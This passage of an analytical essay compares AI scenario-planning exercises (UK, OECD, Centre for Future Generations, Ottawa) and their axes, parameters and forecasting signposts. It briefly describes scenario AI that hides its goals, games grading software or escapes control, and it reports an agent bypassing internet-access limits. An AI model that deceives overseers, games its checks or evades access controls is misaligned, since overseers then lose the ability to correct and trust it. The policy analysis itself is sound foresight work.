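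The actual difference in cooperation may be smaller than the difference in scores. The office defines a 1 as rivalry over military AI that drives conflict and disrupts supply chains. On cooperation, Transformation Economy describes a milder situation, in which countries such as the UK depend on foreign technology and have little bargaining power. A 2 or a 3 would fit it better. Even with a 3, the two scenarios would be two points apart at the same level of capability.

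The scores also show that capability doesn't decide everything. More people lose their jobs to the weaker AI in Open Frontier than to the stronger AI in Augmented Growth. Augmented Growth is more secure than either low-capability scenario.

The office gives a plausible cause for each difference in the scores, which matters because an author can give a scenario any score. It lists conditions besides capable AI that high adoption and displacement would need. For example, AI would have to cost much less than an employee, the UK would have to keep its access to foreign models, and organisations would have to change how they work. Any of these conditions could fail however capable the systems became. At low and middling capability, then, the objection that capability determines the other axes is mostly wrong.

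### The missing versions of take-off

The objection is harder to dismiss at the highest level of capability, because Take-Off is the only scenario that scores 5 and there is nothing to compare it with. It combines AI's hidden goals with an arms race and huge job losses. The set has no take-off scenario in which states cooperate or the systems are secure.

This can make stress tests hard to interpret. Suppose a department is considering a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into AI companies. The treaty would fail in Take-Off, but the department couldn't tell whether it failed because AI had become too capable to inspect or because states refused to cooperate. The first would be a reason to drop the idea, while the second might be a reason to start negotiating early.

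The 2023 edition had two scenarios with a capability score of 5, so it could show more variation at that level. Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for access, 1 for safety and 2 for use. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge scored 1 for access, a doubtful 4 for safety and 5 for use. When the office merged them, it lost the only scenario that combined very high capability with low use, though it still accepts that such a world is possible. Neither edition has a cooperative take-off. Three of the ten scenarios across both editions score 5 for capability, and none of those three scores above 2 for cooperation.

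The office's account of how security affects adoption points to another missing scenario. If people trust insecure systems less, they should give the AI in Take-Off very little autonomy. The office avoids this problem by having the system hide its goals while race pressure leads officials to dismiss the warnings. This is coherent but depends on the deception succeeding. If engineers found convincing proof of the hidden goals in 2029, governments might restrict the system or agree to a joint halt. Capability would be just as high, but adoption and perhaps cooperation would be very different.

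A cooperative take-off might be implausible, but we can't tell from the scores, because the office did not write such a scenario and check whether it was coherent. Adding a sixth scenario would have taken fairly little work, since the office describes its three capability trajectories separately and Augmented Growth already explains how accidents could bring allies together.

### Treating high capability as given: the health department

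Other groups have handled the problem differently. *Advanced AI*, a scenario set from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, keeps capability growth as one of its two main variables. The other is how centralised AI development is, and the UK office expects the two to move together. Two other approaches avoid the link by taking capability out of the comparison.

The Department of Health and Social Care treated high capability as a baseline when it adapted the 2026 scenarios. In a case study published by the Government Office for Science, the department reasons that the strategic question for health and care is how the UK deploys AI, governs it and captures its value, and not whether advanced AI will exist. It redefined four of the remaining axes to suit:

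- Access became whether the system has the infrastructure to run AI at scale, and whom it would depend on as a result.
- Security became whether rules can manage the risks without making the country less competitive.
- Adoption became how deeply the system integrates AI, and whether this builds national capability or ties the system to one supplier's platform.
- Cooperation became whether the UK builds or buys its AI, and how much influence it has over international standards.

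Labour displacement is not on this list, although the workforce is one of the five areas the department used to compare the scenarios. The department chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and extended each further into the future. It then interviewed people from the AI sector, clinicians, regulators, academics and others to check whether the scenarios were credible and complete.

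The main benefit is that officials could concentrate on matters the UK can influence. They did not have to spend time debating how good AI would become, a question on which a health department has no special insight. Comparing Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy is especially useful, because the technology is the same in both and almost all the differences concern institutions, markets or politics.

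However, the department did not fully hold capability constant. Take-Off scores 5 and the other two scenarios score 3, so when Take-Off differs from them, the department has the same difficulty as before in working out why.

The department's selection also leaves little variation in adoption, the subject it most wanted to study: the three scenarios score 4, 5 and 4. The department may have created more variety when it redefined the axis, but the case study gives no new scores. A health service that barely uses the advanced AI available to it would be a natural scenario for this exercise, but none of the three starts from one.

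The department wanted to find the points at which its strategies could fail, and the two scenarios it dropped would have helped. One obvious failure is that AI arrives late or patients refuse it. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, public attitudes keep AI out of some uses in health care. In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 also bankrupts many start-ups, which could leave hospitals with software that nobody maintains. Open Frontier bears directly on whether to build or buy, because cheap open-weight models would let the health service adapt its own systems, though many of these would be based on Chinese models that bring security risks.

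The premise that advanced AI will exist does not justify leaving these two scenarios out, because even a capability score of 1 describes AI well beyond that of 2026. The department could have assumed at least that level of capability and kept all five scenarios.

### Leaving capability off the axes: the OECD matrix

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, held a strategy meeting on the future of global AI governance on 15 and 16 October 2024. According to the OECD (2024), Canada and Greece chaired the meeting, and business and trade union bodies took part alongside governments. The discussion focused on emerging and developing economies.

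Four scenarios structured the meeting, drawing on a two-by-two matrix that the OECD (2024) describes in its material for the meeting. One axis was safety and responsibility, and the other was inclusion and access; neither was capability. In the ideal scenario, global AI governance achieves both aims, in the worst case it achieves neither, and in the other two it pursues one at the expense of the other. Participants also discussed two themes in every scenario. One covered growth, jobs and the environment, and the other covered competitive markets and shifts in global power.

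The October matrix let governments discuss AI policy without first agreeing on how capable AI would become, whether or not the OECD intended this. The OECD's own advisers disagreed when its Expert Group on AI Futures, which had more than 65 members, met in June 2024. Several members wanted to study what would happen if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner, while others thought AGI already received too much attention (OECD, 2024). One suggested "mediocre futures", in which a few AI capabilities advance dramatically and other things stay the same.

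The two axes also seem fairly independent of each other. In the UK's 2026 scores, the nearest equivalents are security and distribution, and their correlation is only −0.18. The UK set has a rough match for each of the OECD's four corners. Open Frontier has wide access and poor security, Transformation Economy has good security and narrow access, and Take-Off has poor security and narrow access. Augmented Growth comes closest to having both good security and wide access. The matches are rough because the OECD's idea of inclusion covers more than access to AI models.

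However, the OECD's axes are closer to goals than to outside driving forces. They describe what governments choose to prioritise, and many of those governments took part. The matrix also has obvious best and worst corners, the pattern that van der Heijden warned against. The two mixed corners are more useful. For instance, a delegate from a developing country could use them to ask whether strict safety rules written by rich countries would shut their country's companies out of the market.

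The matrix cannot show how the pace of AI progress would affect its scenarios. Licences and inspections might work well if AI improved slowly but fail if each new AI system outperformed the inspectors within months. Both cases belong in the same corner of the matrix, so participants could call a governance system "safe" without asking how capable the AI it had to control was.

Capability still affects the OECD's axes even though it is not one of them. The UK office expects more capable AI to narrow access and worsen security, which would push the world towards the OECD's worst corner. That corner roughly matches Take-Off, the UK scenario with the most capable AI. In the OECD's scenarios, the world ends up there because governments neglect both broad access and security. If the UK office is right, governments could pursue both goals and still end up there because AI advanced too quickly for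 them. They would then need different policies, which the matrix gives them no reason to prepare.

The OECD returned to capability when the expert group met on 14 November 2024, a month after the strategy meeting, and discussed two new projects. One would explore how AI capabilities might develop. The other, which could build on the first, would explore the effects on particular sectors or groups, such as health care or children (OECD, 2025). One expert stressed that the group had to understand the technology before it could predict the impacts.

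In February 2026, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which describes four capability scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of them, and they assign no probabilities. The stalled scenario is probably already out of date, because it assumes that AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in October 2025, when their evidence ends, and the time horizon of the best systems kept rising after that.

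Hobbs and colleagues also divide capability into parts. They score AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity, memory and physical manipulation, and add eight variants in which some abilities develop differently from the rest. In "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", for example, systems are strong overall but have one large weakness. These variants are close to the "mediocre futures" suggested in 2024. The UK's scale misses such differences because it gives capability a single score, although a system's effect on a hospital could depend heavily on whether it can remember a patient or handle equipment.

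Splitting the work in two removes the need for independent axes. A group can choose one capability path and ask what could happen to jobs, access or cooperation along it, including outcomes that seem unlikely. But combining the four capability paths with the four corners of the 2024 matrix would give 16 scenarios, more than Oulu's twelve for 6G. Most groups would have to drop some, and they could easily drop the cooperative take-off again because it seems far-fetched.

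## The Centre for Future Generations scenarios and their nine parameters

The Centre for Future Generations had a bigger job deciding which combinations to drop. It started with 512 combinations and ended with ten stories about advanced AI. The team published its definitions and four of its exclusions, so outsiders can redo part of the sorting.

The team doubted that ordinary scenario planning would work for AI, because rapid feedback loops and high-stakes decisions were "complicating long-range scenario planning and traditional foresight tools". It therefore replaced the usual two axes with nine yes-or-no parameters, wrote each scenario year by year, and revised the drafts as news came in.

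The project ran from August 2024 to April 2025. Twenty outside experts from universities, civil society and government advised the team, which deliberately didn't include advisers with direct ties to the industry. The experts received a first draft in September and discussed it in structured sessions in November. Their comments changed the scenarios. For example, the team had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict, but some experts thought a long stand-off was also possible, so the team wrote both endings.

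The Centre for Future Generations published the scenarios in July 2025, without probabilities.

| Scenario | What happens | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications | A Bright Winter, Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | A few companies run capable AI agents and dominate the market | The Agent Economy, Silicon Blackmail |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete for a decisive lead | Hot War, Multipolar World |
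| Diplomacy | A serious AI incident pushes governments to coordinate | Licensed Utopia, Unstable Pause |
| Take-off | AI systems automate their own research | The Cognitive Revolution, Loss of Control |

Even this fairly quick project had trouble keeping up with AI development. The team warned that one or two months of progress could substantially change its projections. DeepSeek released its system in January 2025, two months after the expert sessions, so the team could only account for it in the final reviews. The team rewrote one of the Take-off endings to include a wider range of developers.

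### How the team chose nine parameters

The team first identified 25 parameters that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign an international agreement. To find parameters that were as causally independent of each other as possible, it set aside "upstream" parameters, which matter mostly because they influence others on the list, and "downstream" parameters, which mostly follow from others. This left nine core parameters. The published lists contain only 22 of the 25: nine core, ten upstream and three downstream.

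The upstream list includes a global recession, a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, the result of the 2024 US presidential election, and a discontinuous take-off. The downstream list consists of rapid uptake of AI, job losses, and a decisive strategic advantage, which the team defined as AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence.

The team defined each core parameter as a state that either holds or does not. In the table, FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs when training a model.

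| Core parameter | Holds when |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paying jobs |
| Automated AI research | Agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold, even if nobody uses them to do so |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills over a million people |
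| Scalable alignment | A known method reliably gives AI its developer's goals, even when humans can no longer judge its work accurately |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | The public can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP |
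| US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects, such as investments of over $10 billion, to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding framework that restricts the development of advanced AI |

This sorting responds directly to the objection that the other uncertainties depend on capability. The team reasoned that job losses depend largely on how autonomous AI systems are, so they did not need a separate parameter. That avoids counting the same uncertainty twice, but it also makes some useful contrasts easier to miss. The UK scenarios include two futures with nearly identical AI and very different job losses. The centre could still have written such a pair, but nothing in its list of parameters would have prompted it to.

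Some of the upstream parameters came back as events in the stories, such as China's invasion of Taiwan in Hot War. The team could therefore still use a parameter after taking it off the list, but no longer had to combine it with all the others.

The team wanted parameters that were "as mutually independent as possible", but its reasons for choosing the final nine show that they are still not very independent. It expected powerful open-weight models to make large-scale misuse much more likely, and misuse to affect the chances of an arms race or a treaty. It also thought a clear front-runner would have more time to work on alignment.

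### What the four exclusions leave

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets of outcomes that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and published four of them.

- It excluded worlds with neither automated AI research nor scalable alignment. Without automated research, it reasoned, AI would probably be less capable and less autonomous, so misalignment would matter less.
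- It excluded worlds with US–China rivalry but no automated research, because governments would probably not treat AI as a top security priority without the rapid gains that automated research brings.
- It excluded worlds that combine a clear front-runner, a narrow US lead over China and no multilateral agreement.
- It excluded one of the four combinations of open-weight models and guardrails, to concentrate on misuse of open models.

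The first two exclusions depend on automated research, so it is easiest to count what remains separately for worlds with and without it. The table shows how many outcomes each group of parameters can still take.

| Parameters | With automated research | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | 2 | 2 |
| Scalable alignment | 2 | 1 |
| US–China rivalry | 2 | 1 |
| Front-runner, narrow US lead and agreement | 7 | 7 |
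| Open-weight models and guardrails | 3 | 3 |
| **Combinations (product of the column)** | **168** | **42** |

The four exclusions leave 210 of the 512 combinations if applied strictly. The team does not give this figure and did not apply its rules strictly. It describes its evaluation as heuristic, and the published rules contain errors that a mechanical procedure would have exposed.

The clearest error concerns open-weight models. The team explains that it left out worlds where powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. But the pair it lists as excluded is powerful open-weight models with inadequate guardrails, where misuse would be most likely. The count is 210 either way, since each version removes one of four combinations, but the remaining worlds are very different. The finished scenarios don't show which version the team used. Decentralised Mayhem seems to break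 the rule as listed, because a research collective gets around the safeguards on an open model and hackers use uncensored versions for a wave of cyberattacks. A Bright Winter comes close to breaking the rule as explained, because open models are common and defences mostly hold.

The front-runner rule has a similar problem. Its explanation describes a narrow US lead as at least a year, but the definition says less than a year. The rule only makes sense with the definition, because an American company that is a year ahead of everyone must also be a year ahead of China. Even then, the rule excludes the possibility of a Chinese front-runner.

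Taken literally, the alignment rule means that researchers have solved alignment in every world without automated research. The team presumably meant that alignment makes little difference in those worlds, so one version of each would be enough. Plateau supports this reading, because its AI systems keep learning to trick the software that grades them, which suggests that alignment is still unsolved there.

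These slips probably had little effect on the final scenarios, because the team chose them by grouping similar worlds and discussing which ones policymakers most needed to see. But this means the rules explain at most the reduction from 512 worlds to 210, and the team relied on judgement to get from 210 to ten.

The count also shows that filtering makes some parameters correlated. Among all 512 combinations, automated research has no relationship with US–China rivalry, because every combination appears once. After the exclusions, half of the 168 worlds with automated research have the rivalry, and none of the 42 worlds without automated research do. The correlation rises from zero to 0.41. The share of worlds with automated research also rises from half to 80 per cent, but this share isn't the probability of automated research, since some combinations are much more likely than others. Morphological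 analysis usefully removes worlds that make no sense, but it does so by building links between parameters into the set.

If the links between the parameters are wrong, the scenarios based on them will be wrong too. The rule on rivalry looks doubtful, because governments can race towards a technology they only expect to be decisive. Two governments could each spend $10 billion on AI before it could automate any research. A set of scenarios that leaves out this possibility cannot help a diplomat who wants to stop a race early, when stopping it might be easiest.

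The published exclusions do not rule out worlds where AI agents can triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably do five-step tasks in an ordinary office job. These make up 84 of the 210 worlds, and few people would find them believable.

### Checking the thresholds in late 2026

Readers can check precise definitions against events, which they cannot do with the UK's five-point scale. Some of the centre's thresholds are easier to check than others.

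**The 2024 US election** was the first parameter to become outdated, and any reader of the list can see that it is settled. Americans voted in November 2024, the month of the expert sessions, and the team updated its scenarios to reflect Donald Trump's return.

One upstream parameter tracks whether a leading company has crossed a danger threshold in its own safety policy without the safeguards it promised, which should in theory force it to pause. This assumes that company policies will continue to include such promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). But in September OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models, after an agent got around limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models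 after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The parameter would have missed both events, because Anthropic changed its promise and OpenAI was responding to an incident.

The world is still clearly below the threshold for a **binding treaty**. Reuters reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, but a dialogue does not restrict what anyone may develop, and the team's definition requires at least 20 countries or regions.

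**A threefold speed-up of AI research** is the most important threshold, because two of the four exclusions depend on it, and one of the hardest to check. AI companies publish figures on automation, but in other units. Anthropic stated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. If that work had taken no time and the rest had gone on as before, research would have become about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The true speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with work that humans lead, or lower, because supervision takes time. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), claimed to have built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time. The overall speed-up can't be calculated from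 that claim either. The definition also counts a capability that nobody has deployed, which outsiders may have no way to observe.

**Open-weight models above 10²⁷ FLOP.** The Centre for Future Generations took xAI's Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest training run of 2024. In its slowest scenario, the largest run grows 2.5-fold the following year, to 1.15 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the team expected the largest models to pass the threshold almost immediately. It is harder to establish whether an open-weight model has passed it, because outsiders must estimate a model's training compute if the developer does not publish it. Passing it may also matter less than the team expected, because DeepSeek's low training costs suggest that an open model could be as powerful as the team feared while staying below the threshold. In Decentralised Mayhem, governments ban the open publication of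 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of this threshold.

**A billion weekly users.** The team used this downstream parameter to define rapid uptake but did not specify what counts as using an AI system. If recommendation feeds and machine translation count, the world passed that threshold years ago. If only chatbots and agents count, one company's user figures could be enough to show that the threshold had been met, once they passed a billion. Until then, adding up several companies' figures would count many people more than once.

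The election and the treaty are easy to check because they are defined by public events. The research and open-weight thresholds are harder to check because companies may not disclose the relevant facts. Guardrails are harder still, since a year without a catastrophe might mean that safeguards work or that nobody capable has tried to get past them.

The dated stories can also be checked against events. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, presents a Plateau scenario in which progress has slowed further by late 2026 and a shortage of data and investment keeps companies from training ever larger models. The growth in METR's time horizons and the sharp rise in AI investment both contradict this. A gradual-progress scenario could still come true from 2027, but it would need a different account of how progress slowed. Readers can see this within minutes because the story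 has dates, whereas a UK department would have to notice that "low capability" had changed meaning.

### Linking scenarios to forecasting questions

If a threshold can show that a scenario is out of date, a forecast about that threshold might show it earlier. J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed something like this before the current wave of AI scenarios. Tetlock had recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the best of them scored 30 per cent better than career CIA analysts with access to classified information.

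Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, argued that scenario planning and forecasting have opposite weaknesses. Scenarios cover so many futures that officials struggle to act on them. Forecasts give useful probabilities, but only for narrow questions, and even the best forecasters do little better than chance three to five years ahead. They proposed writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario, to serve as signposts, and having forecasters estimate the probability of each answer.

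Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. For a scenario in which China dominates the world in 2050, Scoblic and Tetlock suggested asking whether China would control a particular island in the South China Sea by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than ten per cent in 2023, and when its state broadcaster would overtake Voice of America among African audiences.

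No single answer shows which scenario is arriving. But if the forecasts for a varied cluster of questions all move in the same direction, officials can adjust their plans before any of the events happen. This is the main advantage over ordinary signposts, which are useful only after something has occurred. Precise questions also make it harder to interpret every headline as support for a favourite scenario, particularly if some of the answers could count against it.

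However, Scoblic and Tetlock's evidence is mostly about forecasting and does not test the combination. People can forecast the answer to a question accurately and still be wrong about what it implies. Somebody has to decide that control of an island is a sign of Chinese dominance in 2050, and that takes the same sort of judgement as choosing the axes.

The centre's scenarios could have used this approach, because the team had already estimated AI scores in each scenario on RE-Bench, a METR test of seven machine-learning research tasks. A score of 1 matches a strong reference solution, and the best AI score in 2024 was 0.75. For the end of 2025, the team expected at most about 1 in Plateau and 1.21 in Take-off. The 1.21 figure was also the median prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting website. A question on whether the best score would exceed 1.1 by the end of 2025 would have distinguished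 the two scenarios within months of publication.

The question would have needed careful wording, because testers had run newer models on only some of the seven tasks and the team suspected that one task had inflated the score of OpenAI's o4-mini. It would also have been useful only briefly, since the team expected scores to level off below about 1.7. METR's time horizons have a similar problem now that the best systems can do nearly all of its tasks. Clusters for AI would therefore need frequent replacement, and should include questions about laws, prices and employment that do not depend on a benchmark.

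The team later moved towards this idea. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations urged governments to pair scenario exercises with "specific, quantified projections". Several other groups have already combined scenarios for AI with forecasts or signposts:

- Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, held a workshop that began with four possible states of the world in 2030. Professional forecasters and subject experts then made probabilistic forecasts to identify which actions would do most to reduce the risk from misaligned AI.
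- The Foresight Institute published two scenarios in August 2025, one about powerful AI tools with limited autonomy and the other about decentralised, defensive technology. It put questions about milestones in each on Metaculus, with a $5,000 prize, as elteerkers (2025) announced in *Foresight Institute launches two possible future scenarios with AI*. The prize was for the best comments rather than the most accurate forecasts, so it rewarded people for improving the scenarios more than for working out which was arriving.
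- Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, turned the idea into a five-step procedure for RAND and Metaculus. A group breaks each scenario down into drivers and observable signals, writes questions about the signals, and keeps those whose answers would be most informative. When an answer contradicts an important assumption, the group re-evaluates the scenario. They illustrate the procedure with a map of questions about AI agents, which shows how it works but not whether it improves decisions.
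- The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* monitors signals for several projections of AI progress over the next 36 months. AI tools find and interpret the news, and human experts review the results, most recently in August 2026. This is closer to a set of signposts under continuous watch than to a forecasting tournament.

The procedure from Agachi and colleagues addresses the speed of AI most directly, because a surprising answer can trigger a revision before the next workshop cycle begins. But the group still has to revise the scenarios. If a department ignored the answers or had no staff free to do the rewriting, it would only have more precise evidence that its scenarios were out of date.

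### What yes-or-no parameters lose

A threshold makes a parameter easier to check but groups very different worlds together. AI that speeds up research 2.9 times and AI that does not speed it up at all both count as a "no". A binding treaty between only the United States and China would also be a "no", because it would lack the EU and have fewer than 20 members, even though it would cover the two countries whose rivalry the team worries about most. A small change can also alter the result. If a company's lead over its rivals shrank from thirteen months to eleven, the front-runner parameter would change to "no", even though the change might go unnoticed.

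The team restored some of this detail by estimating how training compute and RE-Bench scores would change each year in every scenario. Readers can use these curves to distinguish moderate automation in Big AI from stagnation in Plateau, which they might not be able to do with a single yes-or-no parameter. However, the curves cover only two metrics, and the team considers the differences between scenarios more informative than any single number.

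The scenarios lose much of their precision by the time they reach their users. The Centre for Future Generations summarises the five scenarios on two axes, speed and concentration, which it concedes are "not precisely defined". When it later stress-tested European policies for *AI Preparedness*, its evaluators judged more than forty options against short descriptions of the five scenarios and kept twenty that performed well across all of them. For instance, they rated a unified European capital market as critical in Big AI and Arms Race but less urgent in Plateau. A policy adviser cannot learn from these ratings which thresholds the world has crossed since the team wrote the scenarios.

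The method may also be difficult to copy. The team calls its approach pragmatic and accepts that it may not be practical for other studies. It needed eight months, staff who already followed AI closely, and twenty experts willing to comment several times, some of whom could not take part as fully as planned. A city council or a hospital could not easily assemble such a group, but it could use the easiest part of the method, which is to write down what would count as "yes" for each uncertainty, with a date and a public source for checking the answer.

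## Who has the technical knowledge? The Ottawa workshop of March 2025

The Centre for Future Generations had staff who already followed AI closely and twenty outside experts to correct them. Most organisations that want scenarios have neither. A workshop is limited to what its participants know, and critics point out that few people understand the most advanced AI systems.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed risk assessment techniques used in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They recommend scenario analysis to companies trying to build AGI, but warn that it offers no guidance on how to choose or combine driving forces and "largely hinges on the knowledge and expertise of the participants". Unlike an AI company, which can invite its own engineers, a government has to find experts elsewhere. In March 2025 the Canadian government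 tried one way of doing so.

### One day, 30 people and five finished scenarios

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa for a one-day workshop on AI and national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted the workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

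The participants received ready-made scenarios beforehand, in a background paper that also set out the uncertainties. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who both worked on AI governance at CIGI, later published an adapted version of the paper, with a summary of the discussion, as *AI National Security Scenarios*. They do not say who wrote the background paper, but they credit the tables of scenarios to themselves, so they probably wrote much of it.

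The paper used three uncertainties:

- Capability could stall, plateau, keep advancing fast, accelerate to AGI by 2030, or grow exponentially to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which vastly exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks.
- Users could either control AI systems reliably or not.
- The frontier could have many developers, a few close rivals or a single leader.

Five capability paths, two levels of control and three kinds of competition give 30 combinations. The workshop considered five scenarios.

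| Scenario | Capability in 2030 | Can people control it? | Who has it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely above the present | Yes, much better than today | Many companies in many countries |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many computer tasks, but short of AGI | Mostly | Many companies and states, at different rates |
| Hypercompetition | ASI | Yes | Two or more companies or governments |
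| Hyperpower | ASI | Yes | One company or government |
| Rogue ASI | ASI | No | Nobody, once it escapes control |

To narrow the list, Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They treated the plateau and fast paths as interchangeable, and skipped AGI because they expected it to lead to ASI almost at once. They thought humans were very unlikely to control ASI, but kept two scenarios with controllable ASI because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

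ASI appears in only six of the 30 combinations but in three of the five scenarios. At the workshop, the organisers split two of those three: Hypercompetition into company and state versions, and Hyperpower into American and Chinese ones. So five of the seven discussions that Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarise were about ASI.

The participants discussed the risks in each scenario, proposed policies, and could later comment on a draft of the report. Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not mention any resulting changes to the scenarios.

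The scenarios changed slightly before publication. The tables of combinations still define a stall as AI in 2030 resembling AI in 2025, but the full description compares it with AI in 2026. METR's time horizon grew about sixfold between April 2025 and February 2026, so the published stall assumes more capable AI than the participants probably had in mind.

### How the briefing shaped the conclusion

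The workshop's "overarching finding", according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, is that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI or ASI within five years. But the organisers had already chosen to concentrate on ASI, and they asked participants to suspend judgement about whether it was likely and consider what would follow. This is a normal way to use scenarios, but it means the workshop could not show whether ASI by 2030 was plausible enough to plan for.

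The case for planning rests on a separate argument by Cass-Beggs and da Mota that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or ASI within five years would justify preparing, because the consequences could be so great. A reader may well accept this, but a one-day discussion of those consequences among thirty people does not make the 5 per cent figure any more certain.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota acknowledge that their key messages come from background literature as well as the discussions, and that the participants may not all agree with these messages. Such qualifications are easily lost. In August 2026, the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network on security and defence, wrote that an exercise co-hosted by the Privy Council Office had "concluded governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years". A reader would naturally assume that officials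 had weighed the evidence on timing and reached this view themselves.

Organisers can reduce the confusion by publishing the briefing as participants received it. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) did this after it and the Future of Life Institute held a meeting on AI and cyber risk for people from universities, industry and government. Its report includes the three papers written for the event and names their authors, so readers can compare the briefing with the participants' conclusions. The Ottawa report contains only the adapted version of its briefing.

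### What officials lose when specialists write the scenarios

In the Ottawa workshop, specialists drafted the scenarios, and a mixed group tested them by working through their consequences. Other exercises divided the work differently.

| Exercise | Who supplied the expertise | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Oulu, 2020 | People from universities, telecoms, government and industries that use networks | Everything, since they listed the forces and chose the axes |
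| UK, 2023 | Over 70 experts from industry, academia and policymaking | They helped choose the uncertainties and voted on the final scenarios |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2024–25 | Twenty outside experts with no direct industry ties | They commented on drafts, and the team added an ending |
| Ottawa, 2025 | About 30 officials, researchers and industry staff | They commented on the report, with no recorded effect on the scenarios |
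| UK, 2026 | Experts from government, academia and industry | They contributed evidence and tested drafts, and peer reviewers prompted a sixth uncertainty |

The government's own team wrote the narratives in both UK exercises, which makes the two more alike than the table might suggest. In 2023 the team consulted more than 50 experts for its October discussion paper and more than 70 by the time it finished the full report. The Government Office for Science doesn't say how many experts it consulted for the revision. It says it built the evidence base from desk research, expert workshops and peer review, then stress-tested the scenarios through more workshops and peer review.

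Dividing the work let the Ottawa officials spend a whole day on consequences without first learning how reinforcement learning works. Many senior officials can spare only about a day, whereas Oulu's participants needed four months to build their scenarios. A good briefing also stops a group from wasting the morning on a misunderstanding about what current AI systems can do.

The drawback is that the people who will use the scenarios no longer build them. Wright and colleagues listed understanding causes and challenging conventional thinking among the aims of scenario work, and participants probably do more of both when they build the scenarios themselves. An official who argues about whether two forces belong in the same cluster has to explain what causes what, while someone who receives a finished scenario can accept or dismiss it without doing so.

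The officials also lost the chance to add what they knew. Cass-Beggs and da Mota set aside a long list of other variables, including how quickly governments and businesses adopt AI, public attitudes, and whether officials can keep up with the technology. A civil servant may know more than an AI researcher about many of these. The group that discussed AI Stall repeatedly returned to adoption. Its members concluded that adoption, rather than new capabilities, would drive change, and one said that it would "entirely change the national security landscape" even without significant technical progress. In an ordinary workshop, the group could have made adoption an axis, but in Ottawa it was only recorded in the summary of the discussion.

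Relations with the United States are another example. The organisers contrasted an American ASI with a Chinese one, and some participants considered the American one less threatening because the United States was Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if the alliance changed, some suggested that Canada could only hope to be on good terms with the United States by then. Scenarios with a friendly and a hostile United States would have been useful to Canadian security officials, who could have written them without knowing any machine learning.

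Users can recover some of this later. The UK health department redefined four of the office's axes to fit its own concerns, and so did a group in the office's own building. But that takes time and staff, and the Ottawa participants had only one day.

### Would more AI experts help?

More specialists at the Ottawa workshop would probably have improved its discussion of what AI can already do. It is less clear that they would have improved the scenarios, because experts disagree so much about how AI will develop.

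In 2023, the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* reported that the experts it consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070 for the first AGI, while some thought it would never arrive. Several at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. The office added that even the people who build these systems cannot be certain how they will develop. In surveys of experts from 2011 to 2022, estimates of when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing ranged from 2040 to 2068, but the surveys used different questions and definitions, and some had small or unrepresentative samples.

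Technical judgements can also determine which scenarios a group sees. Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out AGI because they expected it to last only briefly. The UK office wrote two of its five 2026 scenarios about AI that matches most people at most cognitive tasks, which is close to what the Ottawa paper calls AGI. Both teams knew the subject well. If the Ottawa researchers disagreed with the organisers, they had little opportunity to change the decision, because the organisers had removed six of the 30 combinations before the meeting began.

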